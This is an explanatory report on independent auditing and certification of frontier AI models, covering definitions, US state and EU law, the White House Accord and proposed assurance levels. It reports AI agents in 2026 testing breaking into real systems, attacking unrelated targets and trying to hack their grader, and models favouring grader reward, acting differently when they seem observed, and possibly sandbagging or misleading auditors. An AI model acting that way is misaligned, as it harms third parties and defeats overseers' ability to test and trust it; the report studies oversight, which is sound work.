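# Independent auditing and certification of frontier AI models

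## What auditing and certifying an AI model means

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text and software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. A model's developer is the company that trains it and controls access to it. In an audit, an outside organisation examines the developer's claims, systems and practices and then gives an opinion. Certification goes further than an audit because an authorised body formally states that a particular model meets a published standard. People who cannot inspect the model themselves, such as hospital managers or insurers, could then rely on the certificate.

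*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. The set of frontier models therefore keeps changing, and their auditors always have to deal with the newest systems, which are also the least understood.

### From a test to a certificate

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might have a model try to break into forty simulated company networks, then report how many it broke into and the test conditions.

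Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The auditor may run evaluations and may also verify individual statements, such as how much computing power the developer used in training.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a defined object meets a standard, valid under stated conditions. Accreditation is a formal finding that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent enough for the work.

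An electric kettle shows how these fit together. A committee of engineers, manufacturers and safety specialists first agrees on a standard, a published document with limits that a kettle must meet. For example, the power must cut out when the kettle boils dry, and the handle must stay cool enough to hold. A laboratory then produces evidence by boiling sample kettles dry and measuring the temperature of their handles. An auditor visits the factory, checks that the kettles coming off the line match the samples, reads the records of faults and complaints, and gives an opinion on whether the manufacturer's claim to meet the standard is correct. Based on the test results and the opinion, a certification body issues a certificate for that type of kettle from that factory, which shoppers see only as a small mark on the kettle's base. (One organisation often does both the auditing and the certifying.)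 Inspectors later carry out surveillance by returning to the factory or buying kettles in shops and testing them again, and a manufacturer who wants to fit a different thermostat has to tell the certifier. If the new kettles fail, the certifier can withdraw the certificate. An accreditation body checks the laboratory and the certifier.

Suppose the developer of Model A, an invented frontier model, claims that it cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. Testers find that it gets into three of forty simulated networks. That result is evidence, but it doesn't settle the claim, because the simulated networks may have been easier than real ones, or the testers may have given the model poor tools and too little time. An auditor would look into these possibilities, check that the tested version was the one on sale, and ask whether the developer had run other tests and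 left out the bad results. The auditor could then give an opinion on the claim. To decide whether three networks out of forty is a pass, a certifier would also need a published standard that sets how much hacking ability is acceptable and with which protections.

Surveillance also matters more for Model A than for the kettle, because a kettle doesn't change after it is sold, while developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

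### First, second and third parties

Who checks a model matters as much as how they check it. In a first-party check, the maker examines its own product, as when a developer's staff test the hypothetical Model A for hacking ability. In a second-party check, a customer or someone else with a user's interest in the product examines it, as when a bank tries Model A on its loan files before buying it. The bank will learn whether the model reads loan files well, but it has no reason to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A third-party check is done by a body independent of both the maker and the user.

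Developers already invite outsiders to examine their models, and much of this work is called third-party assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts it by function. Some assessors check the developer's work. They may rerun its tests, which can expose coding errors or scores that change when a question is slightly reworded. They may review whether a test measures what the developer thinks it does, since a quiz about microbes could measure general knowledge of biology more than knowledge of weapons. Or they may examine how the developer argues from the results to the decision to release, looking for gaps such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Other assessors use their own methods, such as trying to get around the model's protections as a criminal would.

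Other outside assessors add expertise or staff to the developer's own testing, which the Forum calls supplementation. The Forum notes that this has less to do with judging safety claims. The work is useful, but it does not give the public an independent opinion of the developer. A reader therefore learns little from the label "third-party" on a report without knowing what the assessor did and on whose behalf.

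### What an auditor may examine

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The training data are the text, computer code, images and worked examples the model learns from. An auditor may want to know where the data came from and whether the developer had the right to use them. The auditor may also want to know whether the data included test questions, because training on the answers inflates the model's test scores.

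The training run is the computation itself. Early on, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Later it attempts tasks, a grader (software or another model) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that the group's joint work with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, showed that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for as this later training proceeds. An auditor who sees only the finished model may notice this habit but be unable to tell where it came from.

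A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at one point in training, and developers usually keep many. An auditor can test a series of checkpoints to find out roughly when a behaviour appeared. Auditors can also use checkpoints to verify whether the copy that testers examined is the one customers use.

To safeguard a model, the developer trains it to refuse certain requests, runs filters that look for dangerous questions and answers, and watches accounts for signs of misuse. Security against theft is also a safeguard, since a thief who copied the parameters would have the model without the filters. The deployed product that customers use includes the model and its safeguards, along with standing instructions, memory, web search and other tools. A new tool can change what the product can do even if the parameters stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error"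 to test one component by itself and draw conclusions about the whole.

Developers use their models inside the company, sometimes long before release, to write software and to help build the next model. Some models may never be sold. Testing only public products would miss these models, and Brundage and colleagues argue that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. They want auditors to examine the organisation as a whole, including how it decides that a model is safe enough to use.

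### The case for outside checks and the main doubt

One reason for outside auditing is that developers cannot publish all their safety evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company, which develops Claude, withholds some material because it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, because it is commercially sensitive. The public therefore sees the developer's conclusion but little of the evidence for it. An outsider bound by confidentiality can read the rest and report whether the conclusion follows. Developers are also badly placed to judge their own work, because the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also wants to release it before its rivals do. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They also report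 that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then dealt with. This is decent evidence that outsiders catch honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a developer set on hiding something. Several of the paper's 48 authors also work at organisations that assess models for developers, so they have a stake in the case for auditing.

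The main doubt about auditing is whether anyone can yet do it well. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. The Frontier Model Forum adds that assessors design their tests so differently that their results are hard to compare. Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be using them. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks and varied only who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor needs to know how a model treats ordinary users. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer show in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the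 user. Auditors are also in short supply. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and the Frontier Model Forum counts few organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments. Poor measurement is a reason to be wary of certificates, because a certificate encourages people to stop asking questions. It is hardly a reason to prefer developers' own tests, which suffer from it just as much.

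### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, and wanted a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

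Over the summer, AI agents broke into real computer systems while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability. An agent is a model that software allows to act by itself, for example by running programs and opening web pages. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* recounts how the agents attacked business and government websites. In the best-known case, agents from OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring them.

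Other companies then admitted to problems of their own, and Amodei concedes that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Readers may discount this forecast because it comes from the head of a rival company, but the incidents themselves are harder to discount. The agents did their damage during testing, so an audit limited to the product on sale would have missed the stage where things went wrong.

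In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how models are trained and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer for weeks or months with agreed access are commonly called embedded assessors. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that such evaluators were a good idea and that OpenAI would admit them too. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that covers outside assessment. Anthropic announced in October that it had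 begun to give this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November.

These pledges cover access, which falls short of certification. An embedded assessor can look, test and publish, but nobody has given that assessor a pass mark to apply or the authority to grant or refuse a certificate. Amodei's June proposal came closer to certification with its comparison to aircraft, which have to pass before they carry passengers.

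As of late November 2026, no developer appears to have obtained a certificate of this kind for a frontier model, and several of the things that made the kettle's certificate possible are still missing. OpenAI says that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). California has passed laws to register auditors, but who should license them and who should pay them were still open questions for the next Congress as of 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

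Some existing certificates and reviews have similar names and are easy to mistake for an audit or certification of a frontier model. A company can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it covers the company's procedures, not how dangerous a given model is. Outside firms also review AI products built for one job. The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents* describes an accounting firm's review of agents that help banks check customers' identities and spot money laundering. The accountants could compare the agents with banking practice and regulators' guidance, and a human reviews each case before the final decision. A frontier model has no single job, and nobody has yet written equivalent guidance for it.

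## What laws and public commitments require

Illinois is the only American state that requires developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement takes effect in 2028. California has written rules for auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. The European Union expects outside evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions. Six companies have promised the White House that outsiders will check their safeguards. None of these measures requires a developer to obtain a certificate before releasing a model.

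### Illinois orders a yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies in full only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The operation count also includes later training, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting training into stages.

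From 1 January 2028 these companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

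The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first crosses the thresholds, whichever is later. Every year the company must hire a third party to check whether it has complied with the framework rules and some related duties. Those related duties include publishing a report on each new model by the time of its release and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally. The auditor states whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must put a summary and a copy on its website and send the copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

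What an auditor can check depends largely on the developer's own framework. Suppose a framework says a model becomes dangerous once it can break into twenty of forty simulated company networks, and the developer's model breaks into three. The auditor can check that the company ran the test, applied its threshold and reported the result truthfully. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether that threshold is reckless, and the recommendations it calls for concern how the company could comply better. Thresholds might tighten once outside standards exist, because each framework must describe how the developer takes national and international standards into account.

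A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so developers may well worry more about the published report than the fine. An unfavourable report carries no penalty of its own and does not stop the company from selling the model, though it could give the attorney general evidence for a case. From 2027, however, a company must have a current disclosure statement, covering matters such as its addresses and owners, and pay a fee to operate in Illinois.

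The Act also sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. According to Amodei, nobody was hurt in the attacks of summer 2026. A similar attack might still be reportable under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute.

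A developer may eventually be able to meet Illinois's requirements by following federal rules. The Illinois General Assembly allowed this only where the state has designated a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent incident reporting and equivalent independent audits. A voluntary promise to the White House would probably not qualify.

### California regulates the auditors

SB 813, one of two California laws of September 2026 on AI auditors, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors that the agency has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Under the final text, reproduced by the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters in *SB 813* (2026),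 no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in the state. In a release published by the California State Senate, the bill's author calls the scheme a voluntary framework. The public seems to want more than that. In a Carnegie Endowment survey reported by Jefferson Public Radio, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models.

SB 813 started out much closer to certification. In its early form, the attorney general would have authorised private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the developer would have had an affirmative defence, meaning it could defeat the claim by proving that the model was certified at the time.

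Legislators first weakened that protection to a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators then removed both the protection and the certificates. Under the law as passed, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can present the audit as evidence and the court decides how much weight to give it.

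Removing the legal protection took away a developer's main reason to volunteer. A company that hires an IVO now gets only evidence that may or may not help it. But the early draft would have let a private certifier's mistake block an injured person's claim, when nobody had agreed what a competent assessment involves. Given the state of the measurements, dropping the protection was probably right.

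Two other changes made the law more modest. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a middle version would have had a new state commission write the assessment standards, with a minimum level based on legal requirements and an advanced level for systems that went well beyond them. The final law instead has the agency consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an IVO. Legislators also changed what an audit examines. Under an earlier definition, it would have assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. Under the final one, it assesses the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply, so it focuses more on the company's procedures than on the model's behaviour.

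The companion law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out an audit of compliance with state law without registering. The auditor must give the client a signed report that includes the results, possible remedies for each deficiency and any gaps in the evidence. The client doesn't have to publish it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration after a warning and a chance to fix the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. California-licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's rules.

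Illinois developers must start hiring auditors a year before California's register becomes compulsory. Even once it is compulsory, the register may not cover Illinois audits, because "state law" in a Californian statute most naturally means California law.

Governor Gavin Newsom has also asked a group of experts whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to admit embedded assessors, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. Their advice was due in November 2026 and was still pending when Jefferson Public Radio reported on the group in October. Adopting either measure would take further state action, since neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires developers to admit any assessor.

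### Virginia and New York

Virginia has so far ordered a study. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to investigate the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills, so its reading may be optimistic. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes another Virginia measure, SB 384, more cautiously, as an instruction to evaluate whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what effect it would have. Neither measure imposes duties on developers.

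New York's RAISE Act does not require audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds of the amended RAISE Act and of SB 53, California's earlier transparency law, but added an audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also states that neither New York nor California has an equivalent requirement.

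### The European Union expects outside evaluation, with exceptions

The EU AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 requires the company to evaluate such a model, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. The company may do all of this with its own staff. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

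The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter calls for qualified independent evaluators to test models for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet Article 55. Companies that refuse, as Meta did in 2025, must show it by other means. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

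A signatory can go without independent evaluators in two situations. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model whose risks the signatory has already found acceptable. The second is when the signatory looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies could end up relying on the second exception fairly often. How often they do will depend largely on how closely the Commission questions companies that claim to have found no one.

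Evaluators' reports go to the Commission's AI Office as part of the company's report on the model. The public gets only a summary, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Illinois and California laws give no official comparable power over a frontier model. A company can still release a model in Europe without waiting for the Commission's approval.

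### Promises and pending bills in Washington

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord with President Trump, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

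Each company that signed the White House AI accord promises controls that watch for dangerous capabilities and stop its models from hacking into other systems, an internal team to check those controls, and a board committee to oversee both. It also promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). As in Illinois, the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an assessor could confirm that they work as intended without checking whether they would detect a danger in time.

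The Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no set method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. It sets no deadline or penalty, and the outside assessor's findings go to the board committee, with no promise to publish them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who may do the assessment or what independence requires. A developer could therefore have its controls assessed by a firm that helped design them, which California's AB 1405 will forbid for the audits it covers. Desai's own firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the Accord's wording does leave the gap she describes.

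The signatories accept that it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law. People disagree about whether a legal duty produces better audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Californian legislator behind both of the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test their models mainly to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, answered that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both effects are plausible. The Illinois law is open to O'Shaughnessy's objection because it measures a company against a framework that the company wrote, so a company can pass most easily by promising little.

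Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast. The two had earlier released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), with a part on independent verification. DLA Piper explains that under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organizations (IVOs), and large developers would hire them for audits. The FRONTIER Act had not passed as of late November 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

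Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI, according to Finland's foreign ministry. The statement does not bind developers, but Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could combine their economic weight with California's to persuade the largest companies to follow the statement's guidelines. O'Shaughnessy thinks an international system will be very hard to build until the United States has a national one.

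### The measures side by side

| Measure | Who it covers | What outsiders check | Who checks | Start | What becomes public | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Independent third party that the developer hires | 1 January 2028, then yearly | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
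| California SB 813 | Auditors that want IVO status | Nothing compulsory | IVOs, if a developer hires one | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The state's criteria for IVOs | Auditor can lose IVO status |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law | The client's internal controls | Registered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Register entries, but no duty to publish audits | Auditor can lose registration |
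| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Licensing bill possible in early 2027 | No audit results | No penalty for developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No audit duty | Nobody | No audit date | No audit results | No audit penalty |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Companies whose models pose systemic risk; the Code binds signatories only | Each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Independent evaluators; the Commission or its experts | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Summaries where necessary | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal |
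| White House Accord | Six signatories | Whether controls work as intended | Outside auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026, no deadline | No promise to publish | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers | Depends on the final text | Outside evaluators inside the company | Not in force | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| Joint statement | Nearly 30 countries | Calls for independent evaluation | No binding rule | No binding date | No binding rule | No penalty |

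### What one large developer must buy by 2028

The hypothetical developer of Model A earns $5 billion a year and trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sells Model A in Illinois, California, New York and the European Union, and has signed both the EU Code and the White House Accord.

This company must hire one auditor by the end of 2028 to comply with the Illinois Act. The Act sets no date for finishing the audit, so the first report could appear in 2029. In Europe the company must also arrange outside evaluations of Model A for each systemic risk, unless an exception applies. These evaluations are tests rather than audits. The Accord calls for an outside assessment of controls, and the company could probably use the Illinois audit for that, since the auditor must assess internal controls. California, New York and Virginia do not require the company to buy any outside review.

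Many ordinary harms fall outside these laws and commitments. If Model A gave thousands of people bad medical advice, or helped fraudsters steal modest sums from each of a million victims, the Illinois definition would not cover the damage because it would not come from a single incident. The definition also would not cover a model that discriminates against job applicants by race. The European evaluators might examine such harms if the company had identified them as systemic risks, but the four risks that every signatory must assess don't include discrimination or loss of privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology has similarly warned that the industry's proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast.

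Rules on AI-assisted hacking differ by jurisdiction. If a criminal directs Model A step by step through an attack on a hospital, the Illinois clause on cyberattacks doesn't apply, because the criminal is overseeing the model. European evaluators, however, are supposed to test for that kind of help. Military use falls outside both sets of rules, because Illinois excludes the lawful activity of the federal government and the EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

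Timing leaves another gap, because the company could release Model A in February 2028 and replace it by the autumn, before the Illinois auditor had issued any report. At release, the company has to publish summaries of its own risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Illinois sets no minimum for that involvement, so the company could apparently comply by reporting that there was none.

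## Choosing what the certificate covers and how much assurance it gives

Illinois calls for auditors to examine a company's practices, while the European Code calls for evaluators to test its models. Certificates based on these two kinds of work would mean different things, so a certificate has to name its object, the thing it covers. It also has to state its assurance level, which is how much confidence the conclusion deserves given the evidence the auditor saw and checked.

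### A model, a product or a company

The narrowest thing a certificate can cover is one set of model parameters. The Frontier Model Forum mostly describes outside assessment this way, as work done on a model. Parameters are easy to identify, because a computer can confirm that two copies are identical, and another tester can repeat the tests on the same copy. But customers only use the parameters as part of a product, and the same set may run behind strict filters in one product and with no filters in another.

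A certificate could instead cover a product, including its filters, instructions and tools. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, calls for an "independent crash test of the products themselves" and contrasts this with an audit of whether a company kept its word. Under its proposal, government bodies would decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas Illinois leaves that to each company's framework. The article's author works at Fathom, which developed the idea of independent verification organizations, and so has an interest in the proposal. A crash test also covers only the products submitted for testing.

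Brundage and colleagues prefer the broadest option, a certificate that covers the whole company. This includes its models and systems, its computing hardware and how it uses that hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and under what rules.

Model A, the invented frontier model, shows why a sound test of one model can mislead. Suppose testers correctly find that the version on sale refuses to help with hacking. Meanwhile, the developer's engineers are writing software with a newer, stronger model that has no filters and can run programs on the company's servers. A certificate for Model A would be accurate, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a sign that the company was safe. The paper's term for this mistake is "portfolio blindness". The agents that breached Hugging Face were also running internally at their developer, not in a product on sale.

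Brundage and colleagues describe three more ways to go wrong. First, the developer may loosen a filter, or send some users' requests to a different model at busy times, so that the product differs from the one the auditor tested. Second, parts that are safe separately may be unsafe when combined. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when other software splits the job into innocent-looking steps. Third, the public website may be well defended while the servers that store the parameters are not. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

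A wide scope makes measurement harder. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system, and then to several systems working together, adds many sources of variation to the result. She calls it "a mess." Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that even ordinary test results are hard to apply outside the test setting.

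A good certificate would therefore tie each test result to the exact version tested, and include claims about the company only where the auditor examined the company. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an assessment should cover both process and outcomes. A company with tidy records could pass a process-only assessment despite having a dangerous model, while an assessment of outcomes alone would give no reason to expect the company's next model to be as safe.

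### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors in other industries already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier companies. Audits at the lower two can catch mistakes and carelessness, while audits at the upper two are also meant to catch deliberate deception.

An AAL-1 audit, which gives limited assurance, covers one system and takes between a few weeks and a few months. The auditor tests several versions through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model. The auditor can also read the model's written reasoning, switch off the filters, see a few internal documents and interview key staff, but takes almost everything else on trust, including the company's account of how it trained the model. The auditor can conclude that there were no glaring problems, for example that three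 weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could still miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out, or a model the company never mentioned. The paper estimates the cost at roughly $300,000 to $600,000, with very high uncertainty. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples, and acknowledges that some other professions wouldn't call work at this level an audit.

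An AAL-2 audit gives moderate assurance, takes months at least, and costs an estimated $1 million or more. It covers one or more systems as well as the company's wider practices. The auditor relies less on the company's statements than on direct evidence, including samples of training and testing logs, records of release decisions and past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor also checks the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Other checks include rerunning some of the company's tests, looking for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and confirming that the model on sale is the one tested. The auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the audit team. On that basis, the auditor can say that the company ran its tests as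 described and followed its own rules for a release.

At AAL-3, high assurance, a lead auditor and various specialists work with the company for several years. They have full access to every model, may examine anything they choose, and review major decisions as the company makes them. They also track how the company uses its computing power, so they can conclude that it has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. This assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A sophisticated fraud that tampered with the monitoring could still deceive them, so the authors think a very sceptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were extreme.

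AAL-4, very high assurance, borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Several independent teams monitor the company continuously and make surprise inspections. Specialised hardware proves what software the company is running, and inspectors take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computers. The auditors take very little on trust and can conclude that the company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is well funded and trying hard to cheat, though an entirely new method of cheating could still defeat them. The paper suggests that a safety agreement between the United States and China might need this much certainty. It estimates that AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits would cost several million dollars a year, a small amount compared with the $500 million in revenue that brings a company under the Illinois audit rule.

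### What the authors recommend, and why the top levels are out of reach

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might be, for example, those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best in the world. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits at a stated level before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence.

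The January 2026 paper projected that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but described both dates as uncertain and dependent on large investments starting soon.

The upper levels are difficult partly because the auditor must know that nothing important is missing. An employee could switch off a safety feature in seconds, or carry a model's parameters out of a data centre on a USB stick. Proving that no such thing happened is much harder than checking a document. Models may also learn to mislead auditors.

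Secrecy is another obstacle, because the evidence that would convince an outsider is often what a company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement about data without revealing the data, could help, but they still take too much computing power to use on frontier models. Since the paper appeared, AVERI, the research institute that Brundage co-founded, has run a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test questions, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding the questions stops a company from preparing for them, but it doesn't show whether the company has disclosed all its models.

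Even a complete picture of the company would soon be out of date, so auditors at the upper levels need to monitor it constantly. The paper suggests embedding assessors in the company or installing devices that send out a small, agreed stream of data. METR's team at Anthropic could become an early trial of the embedded approach. The paper also recommends that leading companies pilot AAL-3, and later AAL-4, before anyone urgently needs them.

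### Which harms the audit looks for

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into four categories:

- Intentional misuse covers cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and sexual images of children.
- Unintended behaviour includes an agent that permanently deletes important files, as well as loss of human control.
- Information security covers the theft or sabotage of models and leaks of customers' data.
- Emergent social phenomena are harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

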